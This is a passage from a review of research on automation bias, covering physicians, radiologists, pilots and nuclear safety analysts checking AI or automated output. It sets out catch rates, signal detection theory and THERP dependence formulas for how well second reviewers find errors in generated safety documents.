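*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that all 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helped. It shows only that trained physicians were still vulnerable. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. That trial also planted errors in three of six cases, but both groups received them because it was testing a remedy.

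### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez describes in detail, radiologists saw a simpler kind of output. The 27 participants read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The screen also showed a category that the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of a new AI product. To build the readers' trust in the system, the researchers made this category right for all of the first ten mammograms. It was wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. A reader caught an error by assigning the right category anyway.

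In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature, and the right response was to rate the scan as unremarkable.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI mark |
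|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In both experiments, wrong AI output misled inexperienced readers the most. Very experienced mammogram readers still got more than half of the images with wrong AI output wrong. The false marks on brain scans made no difference to the most experienced group, but that group contributed only 30 readings, apparently from three people, which is too few to conclude that senior staff are immune.

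The kind of output may also matter. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps more when it points to a particular spot, because the clinician can inspect it with little effort, but nobody has tested this directly. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A mark on an artery points to a spot, while a BI-RADS category is closer to a diagnosis. For regulatory answers, an expert can easily look up a statement such as "clause 4.2 requires 30 seconds", but can check "this design complies" only by redoing much of the assessment.

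The mammogram figures exaggerate what would happen in a hospital in at least one respect. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 images, far more often than with systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. Sánchez takes the experiment as evidence that radiologists can be misled by wrong advice, but does not treat its percentages as an estimate for routine screening.

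Unlike the two experiments, an eye-tracking study in the same review deals with omissions. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast screening cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They overlooked many cancers that they could find unaided, apparently because the software had marked nothing there. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, but it is the closest medical parallel to a generated hazard list. An engineer who receives a list of 20 hazards may be less likely to find a missing one than an engineer who starts without a list.

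### Checking a value against the rules

The largest experiment on checking AI suggestions involved 2,784 people but no domain experts. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited US residents through Prolific, a research recruitment website, and paid them £1.95 each. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the statement above each table was correct, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". The researchers wrote the statements, copying errors that real language models had made on the same task. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong value.

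The catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error. Participants rejected 82% of values with a spelling mistake, such as two digits confused, and about 77% of values from the wrong row or column of the table. They rejected only 31% of values that were in the right place but broke one of the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although every screen showed the rules.

The last figure needs some caution because it probably comes from a single table. But this kind of error is much like the tunnel exemption, since the number is wrong only because of a rule elsewhere. Engineers who know the rules should do better than crowdworkers, but the experiment can't show how much better. It also had no group that worked without suggestions.

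Reviewers can also reject correct answers. For one company, BlackBerry, the suggested value was correct, but recognizing this required knowing the difference between two methods of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of the participants accepted it. A reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge can add errors this way faster than they remove them.

Beck and colleagues also varied the conditions of the task. Making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong made no difference, and neither did offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants. When participants had to type in the correct value after rejecting a wrong one, they rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct values. A simple comparison put accuracy slightly higher with the extra typing (68% against 66%), but the regression found no difference, so it is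 unclear whether the requirement did any harm overall. People with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

The time participants spent on the whole task had almost no correlation with accuracy. But when the analysis controlled for age, attitudes and other factors, slower participants caught more errors and also rejected more correct values.

### Mistakes that experts share with the model

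Apart from the AI's mistakes in the brain scans and the breast screening cases, researchers had planted all the errors so far. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, instead used errors that an assistant made by itself. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o and retrieved passages from more than 1,000 clinical guidelines, followed each conversation and suggested diagnoses. The physician could see the suggestions in some consultations, but in the others they were hidden.

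When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it proposed the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't. The 17-point difference may be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

In 38.8% of these cases, physicians made the same mistake as the model without any help from it. The researchers had picked difficult cases, so this share would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic. But the wingtip cones, which nearly every model chose and which are also common at real airports, suggest that experts and models can share mistakes about safety rules too. An expert's check is therefore not fully independent of the model, even if the expert works out an answer before reading the model's.

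The suggestions still helped overall. Physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. However, at least one author was affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, and the physicians working without it weren't allowed to look anything up. A tool can improve experts' average results while making them more likely to repeat its errors.

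Experts also don't adopt everything a model suggests. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez discusses, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why access helped so little. The physicians may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions, or rejected good suggestions that contradicted their first impression. If the second explanation is right, physicians have trouble recognizing good advice as well as bad.

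Experts can also miss errors in advice they believe came from a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A company that compares AI-generated drafts with junior engineers' drafts should therefore not assume that its reviewers catch all the juniors' errors.

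### Specialists reviewing nuclear safety documents

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The team used a Microsoft tool to generate the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a facility that will test small experimental reactors. The reactor in the chapter was a hypothetical gas-cooled design. The tool ran on GPT-4o, an old model by then, because the government's cloud service had not yet approved a newer one. Nuclear safety analysts who write such documents then read and commented on the chapter.

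The analysts found many problems in the chapter. One noticed that it gave a reactor power of 600 megawatts, 30 times what the facility can host. Others objected that it included safety systems from different types of reactor, such as using boric acid to control the reaction. The chapter also contained leftover instructions and fragments of conversation between the AI agents that wrote it. The analysts noticed omissions too, especially of facility-specific facts and numerical design parameters.

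They nevertheless considered the chapter an acceptable technical first draft and estimated that it would save about 50% of the time of writing the analysis by hand. The team later calls this saving "demonstrated", but nobody timed the work. It is a forecast by people who had read the draft but not yet turned it into a finished chapter. An analyst who traces every figure back to its source will save less time than one who corrects only what looks odd.

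The team did not measure what the analysts missed in their review. It planted no errors and did not compile a full list of the real ones to compare with the analysts' comments. It also had no approved chapter in the same format to compare with the draft, which would have been a good way to find omissions.

In another part of the project, the team had three AI tools write the same section and compared the results with the design documents. The documents limit leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. The Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, nearly double, while the two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the right number. The report doesn't record whether any of the analysts noticed the error, or whether the chapter they read contained it. A power of 600 megawatts looks wrong to anyone who knows the facility, but 10,500 looks like an ordinary leak rate,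 so a reviewer is unlikely to question it without opening the design document.

In another nuclear study, *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent two accidents in which a tube bursts in a reactor's steam generator, and then to analyse how the operators might fail to deal with them. The analysis was supposed to follow IDHEAS-ECA, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method. Two experts in this method reviewed the result, and one of them appears to be the lead author of a publication describing the method.

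The experts found that the model had skipped required steps, including the narrative of events, the timeline and the analysis of the operators' tasks. It had split up actions that analysts normally treat together and mixed in terms from other methods. It also called some failures "dominant" before calculating any probabilities. Many of these errors were omissions, which are thought to be hard for reviewers to spot. The method's written steps helped the experts because they could check the analysis against each one, but reviewers of a hazard list for a new system have no such template.

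This study doesn't yield a catch rate either, since the model's errors were its own and nobody knows how many there were. But two reviewers who work separately can provide a rough estimate even without planted errors. If one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, the total number is roughly

*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*.

Comparing two separate reviews of a document can show roughly how many errors both reviewers missed. If one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the document contains about 30 errors. Together the reviewers have found 25 of them, and the first reviewer's catch rate is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It underestimates the total when some errors are hard for everyone to find, which is likely in safety work, so the true catch rate would be lower than the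 estimate. Hildebrandt and Arigi had two separate reviews, but they report the comments together and don't say how much they overlapped.

The rail tests from the previous section can't fill the gap, because they used the experts' marks as the yardstick for the tool.

### From a timed case to a review that lasts weeks

A safety engineer reviewing a document works under very different conditions from a physician with six cases and 75 minutes. Some of the differences should help the engineer catch more errors and others should make errors harder to catch. Without measurements from the field, we can't tell whether the engineer would catch more or fewer overall.

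Engineers seem to have more time for checking than the participants in the experiments, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. A reviewer who spent three full working weeks on a 300-page hazard analysis with ten checkable statements per page would have 7,200 minutes for 3,000 statements, or 2.4 minutes each. This is enough to look up a number, but often not enough to find every exception to a clause. The reviewer would also have to keep going for three weeks, while most of the experiments were too short for fatigue to show. If a company adopts AI to halve the effort, some of the time saved may be time in which an author would have noticed a problem.

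Engineers have better means of settling a question than physicians working from a written case vignette. A reviewing engineer can open the current edition of the rule, ask the designer what was meant, or go and look at the equipment. The physician can consult references but can't examine the patient or order a test. This access should help engineers a lot with wrong numbers and false citations, if they look them up, but it helps less with omissions.

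A reader also has more than one chance to catch the same error in a long document. If one section gives a leak rate of 10,500 and another gives 5,500, a careful reader will notice the conflict. A physician reading separate replies to separate patients can't compare them this way. However, a model that misreads a source may repeat the wrong value throughout the document, which will then look reassuringly consistent.

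Responsibility probably raises the catch rate as well. An engineer signs the document and may have to defend it to an inspector or in court, whereas nobody in the simulations could harm a patient. On the other hand, participants in an experiment know that someone will examine their work, so they may be more careful and alert than they would be on a normal day. The £0.75 bonus in the annotation experiment made no difference, but a bonus that small is weak evidence about the effect of having a professional licence at stake.

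The most worrying difference between these experiments and daily use is how often errors occur. In the experiments, 22% of the draft replies were faulty, as were 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten and half of the recommendations in Qazi's flawed group. Researchers need many errors to get a result from a few dozen people, but a good tool in daily use might be wrong once in 50 answers. If rare errors make reviewers less watchful, as Stein expects and Biro and colleagues suspect, these experiments overstate how well reviewers would do in practice. The annotation experiment found no sign of such an effect after three correct suggestions, but that is too few to show what would happen over weeks of use.

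Real errors will also differ from the ones researchers plant. Researchers plant errors that have an agreed correction so they can score the answers. Real mistakes about safety rules can involve requirements that two competent engineers read differently, which makes them harder to recognise. Newer models also make fewer of the glaring errors that put a reader on guard, such as a reactor 30 times too powerful or a stray instruction in the text. A larger share of the remaining errors may be like the wrong leak rate, which nobody can spot without opening the source.

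## Why do qualified reviewers miss errors?

Reviewers who know the rules well still miss errors, often because they never look at the evidence that would reveal the mistake. Psychologists found this in cockpits decades before people used language models to answer regulatory questions, which is why much of the best evidence is about alarms and gauges rather than text.

### A false fire alert

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of computerised airliners through simulated flights that gave them chances to rely too heavily on the automation. In one test, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers reminded the pilots before the flight that five other indicators would also show an engine fire. The alert system then falsely signalled a fire, and almost all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots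 answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Stein places these statements before the flight, which would make the result more damning. If they came afterwards, some pilots may have worked out the right answer only after making the mistake. A fire warning also calls for quick action, unlike a clause number.

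The fire test can't show what pilots would miss without automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that had a comparison group, although its 80 participants were students. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

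In one study, students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3% of the same events for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. The aid still raised the average number of correct responses from 84 to 89, so anyone who looked only at the average would have kept it.

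Excessive trust in the aid doesn't explain this well, because the students relied on it even though they underestimated it. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tried to find out whether people look at the gauges and disbelieve them, or don't look. In a written scenario, 70 students read that the computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They chose which engine to shut down 18 times, with different reliability figures for the computer and the gauges each time. The bias disappeared, and the students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no clear preference. Skitka concludes that people who follow a wrong instruction have usually failed to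 check the other sources.

If this holds for documents, an engineer who opens the current edition and sees "30 seconds" will believe it over a draft that gives 60, and the danger is that the engineer won't open it. But failing to look can't explain every missed error, because the radiologists in the mammogram experiment had the image in front of them and still followed the wrong category. Reading a difficult clause may be more like reading a mammogram than reading a gauge, because the engineer has already seen the draft's interpretation of it.

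### Why checking declines

People have less and less reason to check a tool that is usually right. Stein calls the result complacency and cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people monitor automation less closely when it performs reliably. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, cites the same review to argue that complacency comes from how attention works, not from mere carelessness.

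The decline is easy to understand, because the more accurate a tool is, the longer it takes to find each error. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and always finds any error. A reviewer will find an error every 50 minutes on average if the tool is wrong once in five answers, but it will take more than eight hours if the tool is wrong once in 50. An engineer with other deadlines will start to feel that those hours are wasted, and on most days nothing will happen to correct that impression.

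The reviewer's experience is also misleading, because a missed error looks like a correct answer. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the reviewer catches 20, the tool will seem 98% accurate when it is 95% accurate. The more errors the reviewer misses, the more accurate the tool seems. Stein argues that an aid that is 95% accurate may cause its worst failures only after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Nobody has measured how quickly engineers who review generated answers reach that point.

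### Rare errors

People can miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they are trying hard. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe puts the miss rate in breast cancer screening at around 20% or 30%. He suggests that about half of those misses happen because cancers are so rare among the images, rather than because of bad images or careless radiologists. Telling oneself that the search is important does little to help, since people have little voluntary control over the effect of rarity.

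A baggage-screening game showed a larger effect. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those very rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

An effect this large could cancel out most of the benefit of a better tool. If an item appears in 1% of bags and searchers miss it 8% of the time, it gets through in 8 bags out of 10,000. If an item appears in 0.15% of bags and searchers miss it 73% of the time, it gets through in 11. This is a worst case, because the published frequencies are only limits and the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. With less extreme numbers, reducing the initial errors still reduces the number that get through. If a new tool halves the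 error rate, the whole benefit is lost only if reviewers miss twice as large a share of the errors as before.

Mitroff, one of the researchers, thinks searchers respond to how often each item appears. If so, the rate of each kind of error in regulatory answers would matter more than the overall error rate. A reviewer who finds a wrong clause number every week could stay good at finding those and still miss a lapsed edition, which turns up once a year.

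All of this evidence comes from pictures, and it is much less certain that rarity has the same effect on people reading technical text. In some of the laboratory misses, people had answered "nothing there" too fast and corrected themselves when they got the chance. An engineer who spends a week on a hazard analysis is unlikely to make that mistake. Giving up a search too early seems more relevant, because a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in forty clauses may not follow the next cross-reference.

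### Ability and threshold

A low catch rate can mean that a reviewer is bad at telling wrong answers from correct ones, or that the reviewer can tell them apart but seldom raises a doubt. Signal detection theory separates the two. It needs the hit rate *H*, which is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of correct answers that the reviewer flags. The reviewer's sensitivity is then

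*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Somebody who flags answers at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so *d′* is zero. The threshold is how suspicious an answer has to look before the reviewer flags it.

Suppose that two engineers each review the same 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong.

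| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate *H* | 84% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate *F* | 31% | 6.7% |
| *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) | 1.0 − (−0.5) | 0 − (−1.5) |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 42 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Correct answers flagged | about 290 of 950 | about 60 of 950 |

Reviewers A and B are equally able, but B has a higher threshold for querying an answer and lets through 25 wrong answers where A lets through 8. B also causes colleagues far less trouble. They will notice A's 290 needless queries but won't notice B's 17 extra misses until something goes wrong. An office that judges reviewers by how smoothly the work flows will therefore push them towards B's threshold.

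The theory also explains why rarity would raise the threshold of a perfectly sensible person. If a share *e* of the answers is wrong, the best policy is to flag an answer only when the evidence is at least

((1 − *e*) / *e*) × (cost of a needless flag / cost of a missed error)

times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a correct one. Suppose that a reviewer with a *d′* of 1.5 treats both mistakes as equally bad. When one answer in ten is wrong, the required ratio is 9, and the best threshold catches only 24% of the errors. When one answer in a hundred is wrong, the ratio is 99 and the best threshold catches about 1%. If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a needless flag, the best catch rate at one error in a hundred goes up to 78%, at the price of querying 23% of the correct answers. Real reviewers don't calculate this, but the example shows how much depends on whether they treat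 an undetected error as a disaster or as one more mistake.

In Beck and colleagues' annotation experiment, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct values, which looks more like a greater willingness to reject values than better judgement.

Reviewers have lower sensitivity when they don't open the source. An engineer who has only the draft and a vague memory of the standard can't tell a correct 30 from an incorrect 60, no matter how suspicious they are. The theory fits omissions less well, because when the draft leaves out a hazard, the reviewer has no statement to flag.

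### What a draft hides

To find an omission, a reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page, and a draft seems to make this harder. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman showed that a first estimate pulls later judgements towards it even when people have good reason to move away, an effect called anchoring. Siddique applies this idea to hazard lists, using the example of a robot that helps elderly people at home. An AI trained on general robotics might organise its list around mechanical failures and collisions. An engineer who starts from that list will easily think of another collision, but perhaps not of a resident with dementia who doesn't understand the robot's warning signal.

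Siddique suggests that a draft also diverts effort from searching for missing items to checking the listed ones. Checking is a bounded task with visible progress, while searching is open-ended and may produce nothing. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of a reviewer's effort. An engineer who does think of a new hazard may still drop it, reasoning that the AI has processed far more safety analyses than any person and would surely have listed it.

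Siddique turns these ideas into a model that compares four ways of working. If an engineer working alone would find a share *h* of the hazards and the AI finds a share *a*, then the share found when one engineer reviews the AI's list is

*Q* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*.

The factor *s* is the fraction of the engineer's ability to find new hazards that remains after seeing the list. Siddique estimates it at about 0.10 by multiplying four numbers: 0.8 for the engineer's narrower idea of what is relevant, 0.3 for the effort left for exploring, 0.7 for the share of new findings the engineer keeps, and 0.6 for the time left after managers shorten the schedule. With *h* = 0.85 and *a* = 0.65, the engineer and the AI together find 68% of the hazards, well below the 85% the engineer finds alone.

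| Way of working | Who does what | Hazards found in Siddique's example |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | The AI drafts the list and the engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Independent | Engineers and AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
| AI as a clerk | The engineer does the analysis and the AI formats it and fills in templates | 84% |
| Engineer first | The engineer makes a list and then asks the AI what is missing | 90% |

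No data from safety engineering support these percentages. Siddique describes the values of the four factors as illustrative and calls for experiments to measure them. The paper's "bounds" are formulas for the expected result, and its proofs show only that the formulas follow from the assumptions. Siddique also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This is good evidence that assistance can do harm, but the experiment compared working with AI to working without it, so it doesn't show that the order of work made the difference.

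The table's comparison is also slightly unfair, because the serial figure assumes one engineer and the independent figure assumes three. With three engineers in both, Siddique's formulas give 73% for serial review and 88% for independent review, so a gap of about 15 points remains. With one engineer in both, they give 84% for independent review, a point below the 85% for the engineer alone. This can't be right, because independent review only adds findings. It happens because the formula subtracts blind spots that people and AI share, while the 85% doesn't account for them.

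The engineer-first result depends heavily on how much time the engineer has. Siddique's 90% applies when the engineer's first analysis gets the full schedule. If managers cut that time by 15%, which Siddique considers typical for the independent arrangement, the same formulas give 81%. The 81% is based on the assumption that 15% less time means 15% fewer hazards found, which may overstate the loss, since people tend to find the obvious hazards early.

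The model is still useful because it shows what to measure. In Siddique's example, reviewing an AI list matches working alone only if the engineer finds at least 57% of the hazards that the AI missed. Siddique also states that the AI has to find at least 74% of the hazards by itself, but the paper's own equation gives 84%, so the AI would have to be almost as good as the engineer.

In the British eye-tracking study, readers found 71% of certain cancers without AI and 39% when the AI had failed to mark them. They kept about 55% of their ability, which gives a measured value of 0.55 for *s*. Using 0.55 in the formula instead of 0.10 raises the result from 68% to 81%. Applying a mammogram figure to hazard lists is crude, but it suggests that starting from an AI list does less damage than Siddique's example implies, though it could still leave a team worse off than an engineer working alone.

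Siddique's model covers only missing hazards. It assumes reviewers keep everything the AI got right, and it has no term for false items on the list, so it can't predict whether a reviewer would catch the wrong leak rate in the nuclear draft. It also assumes the hazards an AI misses are no harder for a person to find than the rest. If engineers struggle with the same hazards as the AI, they would find fewer of them even without a draft, and the draft would account for fewer of the missed hazards.

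### Fluent prose

Reviewers of human work use the quality of the writing to decide where to look. A junior engineer who hasn't understood a clause in a standard tends to write vaguely about it, use a term wrongly or copy a sentence that doesn't fit. An experienced reviewer notices and checks the clause. A language model can write equally smoothly whether or not the content is correct.

Suppose that 10% of the paragraphs in a human draft contain an error, and that 60% of those read badly, compared with 15% of the correct ones. A reviewer who checks only the badly written paragraphs checks about a fifth of the draft and finds 60% of the errors. In a generated draft where style is unrelated to accuracy, a reviewer who uses the same method and puts in the same effort, checking a fifth of the paragraphs, finds only a fifth of the errors.

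The numbers are invented, and the evidence for this mechanism is thinner than for automation bias. The annotation experiment is consistent with it, since a visible slip prompted a second look far more often than a tidy number in the right place. Siddique similarly argues that the most dangerous output in a hazard analysis is a list that looks correct but is incomplete. An inspector who receives only a finished failure table may not be able to tell whether an engineer thought it through carefully or accepted the AI's entries.

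### Slow review

Regulatory review takes months, but most experiments on automation bias took minutes or hours. Stein argues that slow review has advantages because reviewers don't have to decide under acute time pressure, several layers of staff look at the same submission, and the regulator has to justify its conclusion in writing. Writing a justification forces reviewers to engage with the evidence, unless they copy the AI's reasoning into the record.

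Automation bias doesn't seem to require time pressure. Stein describes a study in which clinicians across 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases, without the time pressure of a clinic. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. So an extra week for a review will help only if the reviewer spends it examining the evidence independently.

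Stein thinks slow work also has its own risks. Over months or years, reviewers get used to a reliable tool and begin to treat a lack of warnings as evidence that a submission has no problems. A whole nuclear safety submission is too large for anyone to hold in mind easily, so reviewers have a strong incentive to accept the result when a tool can check whether it is complete. Stein also expects responsibility to become unclear when each reviewer assumes that somebody else has checked the output.

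Loss of skill may be the hardest of these causes to reverse. If a tool does the routine conformance checks, staff get less practice at the work they must do themselves when the tool fails. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports a study that found pilots who rely too much on automation could lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations. Similarly, a rail engineer who has always asked a tool may never learn what others know from years of searching a specification, such as that the exceptions for tunnels are in an annex. A longer deadline won't help much if the engineer doesn't know where to look.

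Stein presents all this as a warning about plausible failures, because direct evidence is limited while regulators have barely begun to use such tools. Stein uses the Patriot missile system to show how an organisation can weaken human oversight. In 2003, its operators shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified them, killing three people. A later analysis blamed unwarranted trust in the system's classifications and training that put too little emphasis on verifying them independently. The case supports Stein's point about training and culture, but the operators had less than a minute to decide, so it can't show whether reviewers with months to check an answer would make the same mistake.

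## How much does a second check add?

A second check usually finds far fewer errors than the first, because the easy ones have already gone. With any number of checks, the residual error rate is

*r* = *e* × (chance that every check misses the error),

where *e* is again the share of answers that was wrong before anyone checked.

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A checker who misses 10% of errors leaves 5 of them, while one who misses two thirds, like the physicians who edited draft messages, leaves about 33. If two checkers each miss 10% and their misses are unrelated, both miss an error 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which leaves half an error on average. Under the same assumption, two checkers who each miss two thirds would leave about 22.

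At ten minutes per answer, each full check takes about 167 hours. The first good checker finds an error every 3.7 hours, and the second finds one every 37 hours. The second figure is a best case because it holds only if the two checks are independent, which they seldom are in practice.

### What nuclear analysts assume

Nuclear safety analysts have long had a way to allow for this. It is part of THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which they use to estimate how often people in a plant will make mistakes. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, issued a draft of the THERP handbook in 1980 and the final version followed in 1983. The analyst starts with *N*, the chance that the second checker would miss an error when working alone. The analyst then judges how much this checker depends on the first, and replaces *N* with a higher figure:

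- low dependence: (1 + 19*N*)/20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6*N*)/7
- high dependence: (1 + *N*)/2

In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) rewrite these as a single formula, *a* + (1 − *a*) × *N*. The weight *a* is 5% for low, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high dependence. At high dependence, the second checker in effect repeats the first one's miss half the time and works independently the other half.

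The table applies the formulas to the 50 wrong answers for two good checkers, who each miss 10% alone, and two weak ones, who each miss two thirds.

| Dependence | Good: second misses what first missed | Good: errors left | Weak: second misses what first missed | Weak: errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.5 | 67% | 22 |
| Low | 14.5% | 0.7 | 68% | 23 |
| Moderate | 23% | 1.1 | 71% | 24 |
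| High | 55% | 2.75 | 83% | 28 |
| Complete | 100% | 5 | 100% | 33 |

Two good checkers leave more than five times as many errors when they are highly dependent as when they are independent. A better second checker hardly helps if dependence stays high, because even one who misses nothing when working alone would still leave 2.5 errors. For weak checkers, weakness matters much more than dependence. A single checker who misses one third of errors instead of two thirds leaves 17, fewer than two independent weak checkers leave.

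The 1980 draft also has values for *N*. A checker doing routine work with a written procedure misses 10% of errors, with a range of 5% to 50%. Without written materials, the checker misses 20%, with a range up to 90%. A special one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice, misses 5%, and a hands-on check with measurements misses 1%. When several people check one person's routine work, analysts are to assume high dependence and give no credit for a third checker. For valves, a check of the paperwork alone gets no credit.

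These values predate AI-generated text by four decades and describe people checking valves, switches and written lists. The physicians' miss rate of two thirds is above the range for checking with a procedure, so a 10% miss rate is probably too optimistic for fluent prose with plausible mistakes.

The weights are also less reliable than their precision suggests. Yang and Park note that they had no documented basis and that the handbook itself recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts still use them unchanged. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates of the weights from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they got values between 20% and 100%, all above the "moderate" weight. But they list only pairs in which at least one student failed at both actions, which pushes the estimates up. One of the two values of 100%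 rests on a single student. The data also concern successive actions by the same operator, which may differ considerably from a check by a second person.

A company could use the same method to measure dependence between its own reviewers. Suppose that it plants 100 errors and the first reviewer misses 30. The second reviewer, who misses 30% of errors when working alone, sees the first one's signature and misses 20 of those 30. Unrelated misses would have come to 9. The weight is therefore

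*a* = (20 − 9)/(30 − 9) = 52%,

which is about THERP's high level.

### A second person

When one person misses an error, a second is more likely to miss it too, partly because the second sees what the first did. DOE (1993), a standard from the US Department of Energy, describes a verifier who watches an operator read a procedure, check a label, operate the component and tick off the step. The verifier will naturally assume that the operator did it right, although the operator may have misread the label. To avoid this, the standard has the verifier come after the operator has left and go through the procedure from the start.

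Hospitals have tried something similar with medicines, but staff seldom carry it out as written. According to the consultancy Human Reliability (2024), Westbrook and colleagues found in 2021 that staff complied with mandatory double-checking more than 90% of the time, but only 1% of administrations got a truly independent double check. Mandatory double-checking had no significant association with medication errors. The study included too few independent checks to be good evidence against them. It is better evidence against counting signatures, since a hospital that did so would have recorded compliance above 90% when almost none of the checks were independent. In focus groups that Milic and colleagues held in 2023, intensive-care nurses gave practical reasons why double-checking falls short, such as a ward layout that made it hard to find a second checker. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double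 Check on Double Checks* (2019) adds deference to authority and the feeling that somebody else is responsible.

Teams also have trouble with omissions. Stein cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. Two engineers who review the same generated hazard list face a similar problem when the list leaves out a hazard.

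Keeping the two reviewers apart removes only some of the dependence, since some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose that 45 of the 50 errors are easy, so that any checker misses them 5% of the time, and five are hard, with a miss rate of 55%. One checker leaves 2.25 easy errors and 2.75 hard ones, which makes 5 as before. Two checkers who never speak to each other leave

45 × 0.05² + 5 × 0.55² ≈ 1.6 errors,

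about three times the 0.5 that plain multiplication gives, and more than THERP's moderate level. Almost all of what remains is hard errors. The numbers are invented, but the direction isn't. Whenever some errors are harder than others, squaring the average miss rate gives too low a figure.

Reviewers of generated text are also linked because they start from the same draft. Even if they work separately, both will read "60 seconds" before they open the standard. A colleague who answers the question without seeing the draft provides a much more independent check, but this takes as much effort as doing the work by hand.

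### A second AI

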